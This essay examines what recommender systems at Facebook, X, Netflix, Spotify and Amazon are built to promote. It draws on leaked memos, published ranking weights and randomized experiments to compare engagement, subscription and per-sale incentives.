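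The leaked documents also describe a 2020 staff proposal to remove a boost for posts that were likely to spread through long chains of reshares. After a meeting, one employee wrote in a memo that Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think the company could apply it broadly, and that Facebook would not launch it if it materially reduced MSI. The company was protecting MSI, an engagement score. Executives may have valued that score because it predicted revenue, but the memo contains no revenue figure.

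The 2018 points describe a Facebook ranking system that no longer exists. In August 2021 Facebook said it would give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. It has since filled more of the feed with short videos and other recommendations from accounts that users do not follow. Its owner, Meta, publishes lists of the ranking signals but not their weights. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) quotes Zuckerberg saying on the earnings call for the last quarter of 2025 that Meta was merging language models with the recommenders behind its feeds and ads.

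### X: weights that keep moving

Twitter first published its recommendation code in March 2023. According to Bekavac and Mayer, the ranking formula valued one reply as much as 27 likes, or 150 likes if the post's author responded to it. Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, found the weights in a documentation file. *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, includes his remark that the emphasis on replies was very similar to Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric. Both companies sold ads, so the similar weights might reflect a shared incentive, or one company might have copied the other.

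X released a new version of its code in January 2026 and added its working weights on August 13. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) notes that the new weights cut the value of a reply from 13.5 to 5, making it worth ten likes. Copying a link to a post was worth 40 likes, Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* on the Russian site SecurityLab. The same update let users check whether X was restricting their posts, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning*.

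The weights have changed again since then. Mick's thread *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, written after reading the early December 2026 release with help from the AI model Claude, puts a like at 0.708 points, up from 0.5 in August. Copying a link still earns 20 points, now equal to about 28 likes, and bookmarking earns none. The penalty for a predicted "not interested" tap rose from 43.2 to 55.72 points over the same period, but measured in likes, it fell from 86 to 79 because the value of a like rose faster.

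According to Mick, X now also checks the 200 leading candidate posts for labels that mark attempts to provoke replies, shares or clicks. X describes the reply label as excluding predicted replies from a post's score, but one switch is missing from the public code, so the rule may not be active yet. Other code, currently switched off, would cut the scores of strangers' posts by 70% if they attract more than seven reposts per 100 likes, a pattern X calls "negativity". Both measures suggest that X's engineers do not trust raw engagement to identify good posts, even though their ranking formula consists almost entirely of predicted engagement.

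The published code is an incomplete guide to X's feed. Bekavac and Mayer audited the 2025 version, about 615,000 lines long, by starting from the finished timeline and tracing every component back to its inputs. They found 13 places where working code relied on a model, list or setting that X had left out, and the parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect. The 2026 releases fill some of those gaps by including the weights and what X describes as a miniature pretrained version of the prediction model. But outsiders cannot confirm that X runs the code it publishes. They also cannot use the miniature to learn which posts the full model predicts people will argue with, and the reply weight affects ranking only through those predictions.

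### Do toxic posts keep people scrolling?

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues ran their experiment on toxic posts in the summer of 2022, without help from the platforms. They recruited 742 desktop users in the United States, mostly through Twitter ads, to install a browser extension. For the first two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for 391 randomly chosen users. Text was hidden if a classifier predicted that more than 30% of people would call it toxic, meaning roughly that it was rude or disrespectful enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Neither the recruitment ads nor the instructions mentioned toxicity.

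The extension removed about 7% of posts and comments, usually within half a second, and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

| Change caused by hiding toxic text | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active time per day | −1.3 minutes (9%) | No clear change | −0.6 minutes (7%) |
| Visits per day | No clear change | −1.4 | −0.9 |
| Ads per day | −2.3 (27%) | −0.5 (6%) | Not measured |
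| Toxicity of users' own posts and comments | −30% | −25% | Not reported |

People saw fewer ads because they used the sites less. The extension rarely hid ads, and the ads it did hide were still counted. The experimenters estimate that Facebook and Twitter lost about $440 across all the users over the six weeks, at 2022 prices. The participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on 38 other websites, mainly social media such as Reddit. A platform that hides toxic posts may therefore lose some of its users' time to rivals, as in Ichihashi and Kim's model, where free platforms compete for a fixed number of hours.

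The extension acted after each page had loaded, so the recommenders did not react to it and kept sending both groups equally toxic material. The experiment therefore measures how toxic posts affect engagement, but does not show whether the rankings favored those posts. The effects were also small and uneven. On Twitter, which had the most toxic content, people visited less often, but the time they spent there did not clearly fall.

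Hiding rude posts could also have removed interesting ones, though the experimenters found that the mix of topics stayed mostly the same. They also ran a separate survey experiment in which 4,120 people saw posts of varying toxicity. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to open the comments. People seemed to want more money to read hateful posts again. Profanity had no such effect, and people found the profane post more entertaining than a milder version. So the category "toxic" includes both posts that people would rather avoid and posts they enjoy.

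Two later studies complicate the evidence. *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomized trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbors that sells ads. One trial, in 2023 and 2024, used a classifier to filter both posts and comments in the feed, much as the browser extension had. Users saw less offensive content, but their behavior did not change. Perhaps people who use Nextdoor for practical reasons, such as finding a plumber, do not stay to read arguments, in which case the link between toxicity and engagement depends on what a platform is for.

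In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) repeated the hiding intervention with 664 desktop users, some of them during the 2024 US election campaign. Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations among users who had toxic posts hidden from their feeds, possibly because they felt lonelier. If that result holds up, an ad-funded ranker that leaves toxic posts in the feed to keep users there longer does not always harm their well-being.

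### What engagement ranking adds to a feed

To find out what a ranking promotes, researchers need to compare it with another way of ordering the same posts. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports such a comparison for Twitter, made in February 2023. For each of 806 users, the researchers collected the top ten tweets the recommender picked and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. They left out ads, shuffled the tweets together and asked the user about each one.

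The recommender's picks were angrier by 0.47 standard deviations, or about half the usual spread among the chronological tweets. They were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 standard deviations. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. After reading these picks, users felt worse about their political opponents and slightly better about their own side. They also felt both angrier and happier.

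Milli and colleagues then asked whether people wanted to see tweets like these. Overall, users rated the recommender's picks 0.06 standard deviations higher than the chronological ones, but they rated its political picks 0.18 lower. So even a company with no ads, choosing between these two feeds only by what users say they want, would narrowly pick the engagement ranking.

When Milli and colleagues re-ranked about twenty tweets per user by the user's stated preferences, the resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But almost all of the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the reader's political opponents. Almost all of the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The study re-ranked only those twenty or so tweets, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking,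 and its sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole.

X has since replaced the prediction model, but a newer audit found a similar pattern. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who answered a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. The researchers scored posts in each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds against those answers. The "For You" feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports experiments with 141 and 250 people in which users set weights on the values they wanted to see. The resulting feeds differed substantially from the engagement-based ones.

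Audits like these compare posts, but experiments that change the ranking can also show how people respond. In a very large trial on an Indian app similar to TikTok, Aarushi Kalra replaced personalized ranking with randomly chosen posts. *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025) reports that people then shared fewer toxic posts, mainly because they viewed fewer posts of any kind, and less because they became less inclined to share toxic material. On that app, then, much of personalized ranking's contribution to the spread of toxic posts came from keeping people on the app, which a better ranking of harmless videos might also have done.

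*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested whether less divisive feeds can hold people's attention. Its browser extension re-ranked real feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit in 2024, and 9,386 people kept it installed for at least a week. The alternative rankings reduced polarization but not engagement. Unlike earlier extensions, this one could add posts as well as hide or reorder them, which may be why engagement held up. If platforms can make feeds less divisive without losing engagement, they could do so without losing ad impressions, and advertising cannot fully explain why they have not.

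### When advertisers object

In the three-item example, a celebrity quarrel was worth 20 cents because every minute carried ads at the same price. If advertisers refuse to appear beside the quarrel, it earns nothing and drops from first place to last. Advertising therefore gives a platform a reason to demote some engaging material, if advertisers know where their ads appear and can credibly threaten to leave.

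In 2017, after the London *Times* reported that ads from well-known brands were running on extremist YouTube videos, the British government and large advertisers including AT&T and Johnson & Johnson suspended their spending on the site. YouTube first gave advertisers more control and removed ads from more videos, which cost uploaders money but did not necessarily change anyone's recommendations. In June, it said it would also stop recommending videos with inflammatory religious or supremacist content, even when they did not clearly break its rules. This announcement came a few weeks after terrorist attacks in Manchester and London, when governments were also pressing the company to act, so it cannot be attributed to the boycott alone.

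After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, many advertisers raised concerns about brand safety (the risk of appearing beside offensive content). Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report that Twitter's average price for a thousand ad impressions fell from $1.75 in 2022 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 in 2024. In their experiment, hiding toxic posts reduced ad impressions by 6% on Twitter and 27% on Facebook, so ad prices would have needed to rise by about 6% and 37% respectively to make up the loss. If worries about content caused even a small part of Twitter's 61% fall in prices, hiding toxic posts would have paid for itself there in 2023.

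The recovery in 2024 makes this less persuasive. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues treat the recovery as anecdotal evidence that advertisers respond only weakly to toxicity, and cite research finding that advertisers often do not know when their ads appear beside misinformation. Ad prices also depend on who is still buying and how many ads the platform shows. In 2024, X also sued a group of advertisers, alleging an illegal boycott, rather than relying on cleaning up the platform to win them back.

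Pressure from advertisers is also an imprecise way to improve a feed. Advertisers object to appearing next to certain posts, so a platform can satisfy them by moving the ad rather than the post. X has built software to do this, though one blogger says it sometimes reorders the posts too. Advertisers also avoid some topics that serve the public well. YouTube limits ads on many videos about wars and other sensitive events, and a careful documentary can fall into the same category as a sensational one. Brin and Page had a similar worry about search results in 1998.

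### Is advertising the cause?

ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), written by one of the economists behind the browser experiment, argues that because platforms need users to view or click as many ads as possible, their algorithms have to supply whatever keeps people engaged. Ad impressions fell when toxic posts disappeared, which supports part of this account by showing that such posts can earn a platform money. But the experiment changed the posts and not the revenue model, so it cannot show what the same companies would have ranked highly if they had charged a fee.

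Platforms may rely on engagement because it is convenient, rather than because advertising funds them. Ziv Epstein, first author on the study of 715 X users, told Stanford HAI that platforms use engagement as their main measure of interest because it is easy to measure. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe users' stated preferences. The BBC, which carries no advertising in Britain, has trained recommenders for its audio app on what people play, and subscription services also learn from what people watch and listen to.

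Advertising alone also explains the histories of the three feeds poorly. X sold ads both when its ranking valued a reply at 27 likes and when it valued one at ten. Facebook sold ads when an angry reaction earned a post five points and continued to do so after the reaction earned none. YouTube made its money in much the same way before and after it stopped rewarding clicks. Advertising limited these choices, since a ranking that drove away a site's users would have been ruinous, but the companies could make money from ads with many different weights.

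A more defensible claim is that advertising makes companies slower to correct engagement ranking when the correction reduces the time users spend. The 2020 Facebook memo offers some support, since staff had to show that their fix would not reduce MSI, but a company funded by fees might have required the same.

Recommendation systems can also use engagement signals to demote posts. Hacker News, a discussion site run by the investment firm Y Combinator, has no display ads and ranks stories mainly by votes and age. It demotes stories that have far more comments than votes, because that pattern often means people are fighting. X, which sells ads, has a dormant "negativity" rule that uses the ratio of reposts to likes in a similar way.

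## What do subscription services learn to promote?

The history of ad-funded feeds does not show whether engagement ranking comes from advertising or from convenience. Subscription services offer a comparison because they do not earn money directly from longer viewing. In detailed published accounts of their recommenders, engineers at Netflix and Spotify write about keeping people satisfied for months, but both companies train their systems on what people play, mainly because renewal is hard to learn from.

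### Why renewal makes a poor training label

Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues explain in *Deep learning for recommender systems* (2021) that Netflix can measure the value of its recommender by the increase in member retention, because satisfied members keep paying. This works for a whole recommender, which a company can test on millions of people. But a training label has to indicate whether showing a particular title to a particular person was a good idea. A member may scroll past hundreds of titles between two monthly payments, and the payment provides only one yes-or-no signal for all of them.

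*Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* (Maystre, Russo and Zhao, 2023), a paper from Spotify, compares measuring the long-term effect of one recommendation to measuring how one unhealthy meal affects a person's lifetime health. In the earlier example, detecting a change of 0.2 percentage points in a 90% renewal rate took about 360,000 people per group. If recommending a single title changed the rate by 0.01 points, a twentieth as much, detecting that title's effect would take 400 times as many people, or about 144 million per group.

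It is also hard to know how much each recommendation contributed. Suppose someone tries a podcast because of a recommendation, forgets about it, sees it again on the home page two weeks later and becomes a regular listener. Both recommendations mattered, and the first would have had much less effect without the second. Separate teams at Spotify run features such as the home page and search, and each works toward its own immediate results, so no team controls the whole path from discovery to habit. Many subscribers would also renew regardless of what they saw that month, and others cancel because they have lost a job, so their decisions are weak evidence about the recommendations.

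Even a test of a complete new ranking may not accurately show how it affects renewals. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. It notes that a test of typical length may not measure retention accurately when people decide every 30 days whether to renew.

### How Netflix builds a substitute

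*Recommending for Long-Term Member Satisfaction at Netflix* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes retention as the "north star" but considers optimizing for it alone impractical. Netflix instead uses a proxy reward, a number computed from what a member does with one recommended title. The simplest version gives one point if the member plays the title and none otherwise. Because that encourages clickbait, Netflix also looks at whether the member finishes the title and gives it a thumbs-up.

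The engineers improve this reward by trial and error. They form a hypothesis about which behavior indicates lasting satisfaction, write it into the reward, train a new recommender to maximize that reward, and run an A/B test against the old one. Sometimes the new model earns more reward on past data but does no better, or even worse, with real members. Pan and colleagues usually attribute this to the reward and adjust it until the model that earns more reward also wins the A/B test.

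Some feedback arrives late. A member might start a series tonight and finish it six weeks later, and waiting for that outcome would leave the recommender out of date, especially about new titles. So a second model predicts the missing feedback from what the member has done so far, and the reward uses that prediction. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that the reward still depends on observed behavior, such as how much of the series the member watched in the first few days.

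Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *GenPage*, describe how a newer Netflix recommender uses these rewards. GenPage is a single model that generates the whole home page, in place of the usual chain of stages. Every title that appeared on a member's page gets a reward. A series that the member binged in one night earns more than a film they watched for ten minutes, and a title they saw but abandoned gets a negative reward. In training, the sign of the reward marks the example as a success or a failure, and its size determines how heavily the example counts. Leaving aside some extra failures that the engineers add at random, a model trained this way learns the odds

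$$\text{odds}=\frac{\text{sum of the positive rewards}}{\text{sum of the sizes of the negative rewards}}$$

for showing a given title to a given kind of viewer. YouTube's 2016 method worked similarly, with watch time in place of the reward.

In an invented example, a binge earns a reward of 5, a short play earns 1 and an abandoned title earns −0.1. If 1,000 showings of a series lead to 40 binges, its odds are 200/96, or about 2.1. If 1,000 showings of a film lead to 100 short plays, its odds are 100/90, or about 1.1. The series ranks first, although members play the film more than twice as often. If a binge earned only 2, the series' odds would be about 0.8 and the film would rank first. Netflix does not publish the real values, but says it tunes them through live tests to match long-term satisfaction.

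### How the substitute turns back into engagement

Those live tests also rely on engagement. Wang and colleagues report that in a two-week test, GenPage raised the "core user engagement metric we use for launch decisions" by 0.24%, one of the largest gains from an algorithm in recent years. They do not define the metric. By this account, Netflix trains its recommender on viewing behavior and then uses engagement to decide whether to launch it. Netflix chose these measures in the hope of keeping subscribers, but renewal itself may not be part of either one.

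Other Netflix publications describe the goal in similar terms. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) describes tests aimed at "member retention and medium term engagement". In a shareholder document about 2024, Netflix called engagement "our best proxy for customer satisfaction". *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (Zielnicki et al., 2025) estimates what Netflix's recommender is worth by measuring the extra engagement it generates.

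The GenPage test also unintentionally changed the mix of titles members saw, shifting the balance between new and established titles, between series and films, and between titles with higher and lower "engagement quality". Wang and colleagues suspect that the new model personalizes more precisely and so exposes flaws in a reward system designed for the old one, as Goodhart's law would predict.

*Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (Aridor, Chou and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on 8.56 million Netflix subscribers. From February to April 2025, Netflix kept a random group of members on an old version of its recommender and compared them with members who received every update. Two months of ordinary updates raised viewing hours by 0.37% and days with at least one play by 0.21%. The updates also moved viewing from the most popular 5% of titles toward moderately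 popular ones, although none of them aimed to do so.

Members gave 0.57% more thumbs-up ratings in total, but gave them to a slightly smaller share of the titles they played. Aridor and colleagues suggest that better recommendations led people to start additional titles, which suited them less well on average. The main text gives no estimate of the effect on cancellations, so it does not show whether the extra viewing kept anyone subscribed.

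Netflix has stronger evidence that short tests predict longer ones. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared conclusions based on 14 days of data with conclusions based on 63 days. The two agreed about 95% of the time, but a rule that called every test inconclusive would have agreed about 79% of the time, because that share of the 63-day results showed no clear effect. The 14-day data supported 65% of the changes that the 63-day data supported, and never supported a change that proved significantly harmful. Both sets of data measured the same outcome, so the study shows that two weeks of an outcome can often stand in for two months of it, but it doesn't test whether viewing can stand in for renewal.

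The experts at the workshop rarely see an effect reverse between the short and long run. Sigerson and colleagues say the exceptions include changes to content quality. For example, YouTube once lowered the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group. The experts also distrust retention forecasts based on ordinary usage records, because people with more free time tend both to watch more and to stay longer.

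### Spotify's podcast experiments

Maystre, Russo and Zhao found a way to put longer-term behavior into the ranking score itself. They noticed that the podcasts people are most likely to try are often not the ones they keep listening to. Their score for a podcast that the user has never played is

$$\text{score}=P\,(1+D),$$

where $P$ is the probability that the user tries the podcast if Spotify recommends it, and $D$ is the number of days in the following two months on which a user who tries it would return. A podcast with a 20% chance of a first listen and one expected return day scores 0.4. Another with a 10% chance and seven return days scores 0.8 and ranks higher.

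The researchers tested the score in 12 markets with shows original and exclusive to Spotify. They gave each user one recommendation and tracked listening for 60 days. For 37% of users, every method in the test picked the same show. Among the rest, fewer people tried the recommended show than when Spotify ranked by $P$ alone, so Spotify would have rejected the new score if it had judged the test by first listens. But total minutes spent on the recommended show rose by 81%, and the number of days with a listen rose by 32%.

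The new score still measures listening, but over two months instead of one day. A listening habit is also not quite the same as satisfaction. The shows were exclusive to Spotify, so regular listeners could not hear them on a rival service. The habit could therefore help Spotify keep subscribers even if they would have liked another company's podcasts just as much.

An earlier experiment raises the possibility that increasing listening could reduce loyalty. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on Spotify. For two weeks in spring 2019, everyone saw a shelf of ten podcasts near the top of the home page. One group got shows that a neural network picked using their music listening and demographic details, while the other got the most popular shows among people of their gender,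 age group and country.

In one experiment, personalization increased podcast streams per user by 29%, entirely because more people started listening. Each listener's range of categories narrowed by about 11% on average, while the differences between listeners grew by 6%. The researchers measured range by Shannon entropy, which is zero for someone who plays a single category and rises as listening spreads more evenly over more categories. Some of the narrowing may come from how creators label their shows, because playing a single podcast with four category tags counts as varied listening. The effects faded quickly after the experiment ended.

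Narrower listening could matter to a subscription business. Holtz and colleagues cite an observational study of Spotify in which people with more varied listening were less likely to leave and more likely to start paying. If variety causes loyalty, a recommender that maximizes streams could drive subscribers away. But the correlation may exist because keen music fans both listen widely and keep their subscriptions, and the podcast experiment did not measure cancellations. Kellogg Insight's *What Lures Netflix Viewers?* says that Netflix values varied viewing because of similar correlations on other services. In the 2025 Netflix test, better recommendations led people to play 1.2% more distinct titles, so personalization does not always narrow what people choose.

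### Finishing a series and leaving

Netflix's reward function counts a one-night binge as a sign of strong satisfaction. Experiments at a smaller service suggest that a binge can also mean the viewer is running out of things to watch.

Godinho de Matos and Ferreira (2020), in *The Effect of Binge-Watching on the Subscription of Video on Demand*, ran two randomized trials with a telecommunications company. In the first, households got free access to a channel showing films and series. Households that could also play earlier episodes were about 10% less likely to subscribe afterward than households without the free offer. The channel had no such effect when it lacked this feature. In the second trial, households got a streaming service free for three months, and those that binged were again less likely to pay for it later. A disproportionate number of them complained that the catalog did not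 refresh quickly enough.

The company also texted some households every two weeks to suggest series that a recommender had chosen for them. Those households did not become less likely to subscribe. Generic reminders to use the service did not help.

*When Less Is More* (Godinho de Matos, Mamadehussene and Ferreira, 2025) tested release schedules during a free trial. Some viewers got every episode of several new series at once, while others had to wait for new episodes. There were four series, including *Big Little Lies* and *The Young Pope*, according to MediaCat's *Drip don’t dump TV series to boost retention, says study*. Viewers who got everything at once watched more in the first week. The others came back more often, explored more of the catalog and were 48% more likely to continue using the service.

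The 48% increase is modest in absolute terms. *Weekly Episode Releases Drive Higher Viewer Engagement and Subscriptions on Streaming Platforms* (INFORMS, 2025) reports that 3.48% of the all-at-once group subscribed after the trial. Gradual release raised that by about 1.7 percentage points, or one extra subscriber for every 60 or so viewers. The advantage was smaller for the heaviest binge-watchers.

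These trials changed what people could watch and when, but not the ranking. They also measured whether people started paying, which may not predict whether long-standing subscribers renew. Netflix has a far larger catalog, so a member who finishes one series has more to watch next, and a binge may well be a good sign there. Even so, MediaCat reports that the share of Netflix shows released all at once fell from 89% in 2024 to 68% in 2025. At a small service, a recommender trained on hours watched could push people through the catalog quickly when slower viewing would keep them paying longer.

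### When a successful test shrinks the audience

A test can mislead a company even if it measures cancellations directly, because subscribers differ in how readily they leave. Ma (2024), in *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users*, shows this with a simple model. The same number of new subscribers arrives every month, and each subscriber leaves at the end of a month with probability

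$$(1-q)(1-e).$$

Here $q$ is the quality of the recommendations the person receives, and $e$ is their general tendency to stay, which the service cannot observe. In one example, half of new subscribers get good recommendations ($q=0.75$) and half get poor ones ($q=0.25$). Each half contains equal numbers of people who are slow to leave ($e=0.75$) and quick to leave ($e=0.25$). A new algorithm raises quality for the poorly served by 75%, to about 0.44, and lowers it for the well served by 6%, to about 0.70. The average length of a subscription is one divided by the monthly probability of leaving:

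| New subscribers (a quarter each) | Average stay before | Average stay after |
|---|---|---|
| Well served, slow to leave | 16.0 months | 13.5 months |
| Well served, quick to leave | 5.3 | 4.5 |
| Poorly served, slow to leave | 5.3 | 7.1 |
| Poorly served, quick to leave | 1.8 | 2.4 |
| **All** | **7.1** | **6.9** |

In the first month, the new algorithm cuts the share of subscribers who cancel from 14.1% to 13.6%, so a test would favor it. But the average stay gets shorter, and the number of subscribers eventually falls by about 3.5%. The test counts every prevented cancellation equally, although keeping someone who will soon leave anyway brings in fewer months of fees than keeping someone who would then stay for over a year. In Ma's simulation, the number of subscribers stays above its original level until the seventh month, so even a six-month trial could look like a success.

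This is a mathematical result about a simplified service, and it holds only if the proportional gain for poorly served subscribers is more than nine times the loss for well-served ones. The workshop's experts rarely see such reversals in practice, but that is only partly reassuring, since few tests last long enough to reveal one that takes seven months to appear.

### Wavering subscribers and idle ones

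A subscription service has a particular reason to please people who might cancel. If the chance of renewal follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve, a small improvement in satisfaction has about 13 times as much effect on someone with a 50% chance of renewing as on someone with a 98% chance. This difference matters when the company has to choose between people, such as when a new algorithm helps one group and hurts another, or when it decides which shows to buy. Ma's example shows how a company could favor wavering subscribers too much. The difference does not change the best order of titles for either person, because it multiplies the value of every title for that person by the same amount.

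The service might also want to leave some subscribers alone. Someone who pays every month but hardly watches costs little to serve, especially if the company pays royalties per play. An email about a new series might bring that person back, or it might remind them to cancel. If canceling is more likely, the company earns more by not sending the email. This incentive should have little effect on the home page, which idle subscribers don't open, and more effect on emails and notifications.

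The published evidence fits the first incentive better. Netflix rewards plays and penalizes titles that people ignore, and Spotify adopted a score that favors shows people return to. A company that wanted idle subscribers would have little reason to do either. The text messages in the telecommunications trial also show that recommendations can persuade people to pay who might not otherwise.

This evidence doesn't rule out the second incentive, to avoid reminding inactive subscribers that they are paying, but that incentive is still only inferred from how the business earns money. The households in that trial were deciding whether to start paying, so they had no subscription to cancel if they got a reminder. Spotify's 2019 experiment included only people who visited the home page, which left out subscribers who had stopped using the service. A company could design its ranking to encourage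 viewing and still avoid contacting people who had stopped watching.

### Plans with ads

Netflix has sold a cheaper plan with ads since November 2022, so an extra hour of viewing now earns it ad revenue from some members but not others. If it ranked titles only by income, the two groups might see different home pages. Wang and colleagues describe a single reward system for the home page and do not say whether it treats members who see ads differently. Pan and colleagues mention ads only to say that clicks may be a reasonable reward for choosing which ad to show.

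Netflix might not need to visibly change its ranking when it adds ads, because the plays and engagement it already rewards would also tend to bring in advertising money. Even if the metric stayed the same, advertising could have influenced it, because Netflix might have changed the metric if ads had not made engagement more valuable.

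## What do recommenders promote when the platform earns on each sale?

A shop can usually find out within days whether a recommendation led to a sale and how much that sale earned, whereas a subscription service has to guess whether a recommendation helped to keep a subscriber. Travel sites, app stores and film rental services also earn on each sale. Engineers at all these businesses have less need for proxies such as minutes watched, and they can include earnings directly in the ranking score.

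### Relevance times margin

The simplest such score for user $u$ and item $i$ is

$$\text{score}(u,i)=P(u,i)\times m_i,$$

where $P$ is the chance that the user buys the item after seeing it, and $m_i$ is what the platform earns if they do. Take an invented shop that has to choose between two $40 coffee grinders. An outside seller's grinder has a 10% chance of selling and would earn the shop a 15% commission, or $6. The shop's own grinder has a 7% chance of selling, but its margin is $10. The expected profit is 60 cents for the outside grinder and 70 cents for the shop's own, so the worse match ranks first. For every 100 shoppers, three fewer buy a grinder and the shop earns $10 more.

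Even if every seller paid the same commission rate, the score would still favor higher-priced products, because 15% of a higher price is more money. An $80 grinder with a 6% chance of selling would earn the platform 72 cents per showing, more than either of the others.

*Economic Recommender Systems* (2023), a systematic review, lists this formula among the earliest approaches to profit-aware recommendation. Many of the methods it covers re-rank recommendations. *Value-aware Recommendation based on Reinforced Profit Maximization in E-commerce Systems* (2019) describes a system that builds profit into the training instead. It converts each kind of user action into an expected profit and adds these up into a single reward. If one click in 50 led to a sale worth $10 to the shop, for instance, a click would count as 20 cents. The system then uses reinforcement learning, or training by trial and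 error toward a reward, to find the list with the highest expected profit. The researchers tested it on benchmark datasets and then on real customers of a commercial site, measuring both profit and ranking quality.

Simulations suggest that steering users slightly toward profitable items raises profit, but steering them further does not. In *Price and Profit Awareness in Recommender Systems* (2017), simulated users were more likely to buy items that matched their tastes. Showing each user the ten items with the highest predicted ratings earned an average profit of 1.30, less than any of the profit-aware rankings. Including items with predicted ratings as low as 4.5 raised profit by giving the shop more profitable products to choose from. Profit stopped rising when the minimum rating was set below 4.5.

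These simulations provide little evidence about whether customers come back. *Beyond Personalization* notes that few researchers have asked users how satisfied they are with profit-optimized recommendations, and that most work in the field focuses on short-term profit. Product returns can also change the ranking. If one in five buyers returned the shop's own grinder and nobody returned the other, the expected profit on the shop's grinder would fall from 70 cents to 56, before any handling costs, and the outside grinder would rank first.

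### When steering pays

Economists studied this problem before most shops had recommenders. Hagiu and Jullien (2011), in *Why do intermediaries divert search?*, model a company that helps consumers find stores but can make them search longer than they would like, much as supermarkets do by putting the milk at the back. Longer searches raise the company's income from each visit but reduce the number of visits. In an earlier draft, they found that the company is more likely to make its search worse when it earns more from customers of a little-known store than from customers of a popular one.

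In the grinder example, steering raises the shop's income per visit from 60 to 70 cents, so it is profitable if it drives away fewer than one visit in seven. Shoppers are more likely to leave if a rival shop is a click away and they can tell that the results have become worse. Amazon may face little risk of this. In *Measuring Self-Preferencing on Digital Platforms*, Jürgensmeier and Skiera (2023) surveyed consumers, who overwhelmingly believed that Amazon favored its own products, but most said that proof of it would not change how they shopped there.

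*Strategic Search Diversion, Product Affiliation and Platform Competition* (Hagiu and Jullien, 2013) finds that platforms that charge an entry fee have weaker incentives to steer users away from what they want, presumably because people will pay less for access to a platform where they cannot find it. Amazon's paid membership, Prime, should therefore discourage steering. But members who have already paid for free delivery may also be slower to shop elsewhere, which would make steering less risky for Amazon.

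Biased recommendations can help or harm shoppers. De Cornière and Taylor (2019), in *A model of biased intermediation*, call the interests of sellers and consumers congruent when a seller earns more from each customer by offering something better. A favored seller then has a reason to improve its offer, and consumers can end up better off than with a neutral ranking. For example, a manufacturer that expects a prominent position might spend more on design because it can spread the cost over more sales. Interests conflict when a seller earns more by giving customers less. In that case, the favored seller raises its price and consumers are worse off. De Cornière and Taylor conclude that the right remedy depends on which situation a market is in, so a rule that helps hotel guests might not help software buyers.

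A company with only one product can also recommend it too much. In *Inflated Recommendations*, Peitz and Sobolev (2025) study a monopolist selling a single product that people can judge only after using it. They identify conditions under which the monopolist's personalized recommendations persuade people to make purchases that reduce overall welfare.

### When Amazon runs out of stock

The test proposed earlier would compare two items that suit a user equally well but earn the platform different amounts. In *Steering via Algorithmic Recommendations*, Chen and Tsai (2021) came close to this by following the same product before and after Amazon ran out of it.

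Amazon both runs a marketplace and sells goods in it. When an outside seller makes a sale, Amazon gets a commission of around 15%. When Amazon is the seller, it keeps the whole price but has to pay for the goods. Many products have both kinds of seller on the same page. Chen and Tsai tracked "Frequently Bought Together", a box on each product page that suggests up to two more items. They collected its recommendations for 6.7 million products, each with more than 100 reviews, five times, typically ten days apart.

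When Amazon ran out of a product that outside sellers still offered, the chance that a given page would recommend it fell by 8 percentage points. The product and its page stayed the same, so differences in quality cannot explain the drop. Price and popularity explain little of it, since a 20% change in either moved the chance of a recommendation by no more than about 0.3 points.

Chen and Tsai also checked whether Amazon's recommender was avoiding slow or expensive delivery. The drop was still 6.5 points for products with outside sellers who used Amazon's warehouses and shipping. The effect also remained when they added $37.87 to the outside sellers' prices, which is more than nearly all of those sellers charged for delivery. Recommendations barely changed when outside sellers started or stopped selling a product.

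Amazon favored its own stock more where doing so could earn it more: on the pages of popular products, and in categories where a recommendation did more to link the sales of two items. Recommendations that led to products Amazon sold were also significantly less effective than those that led to other sellers' products, which suggests some were worse matches.

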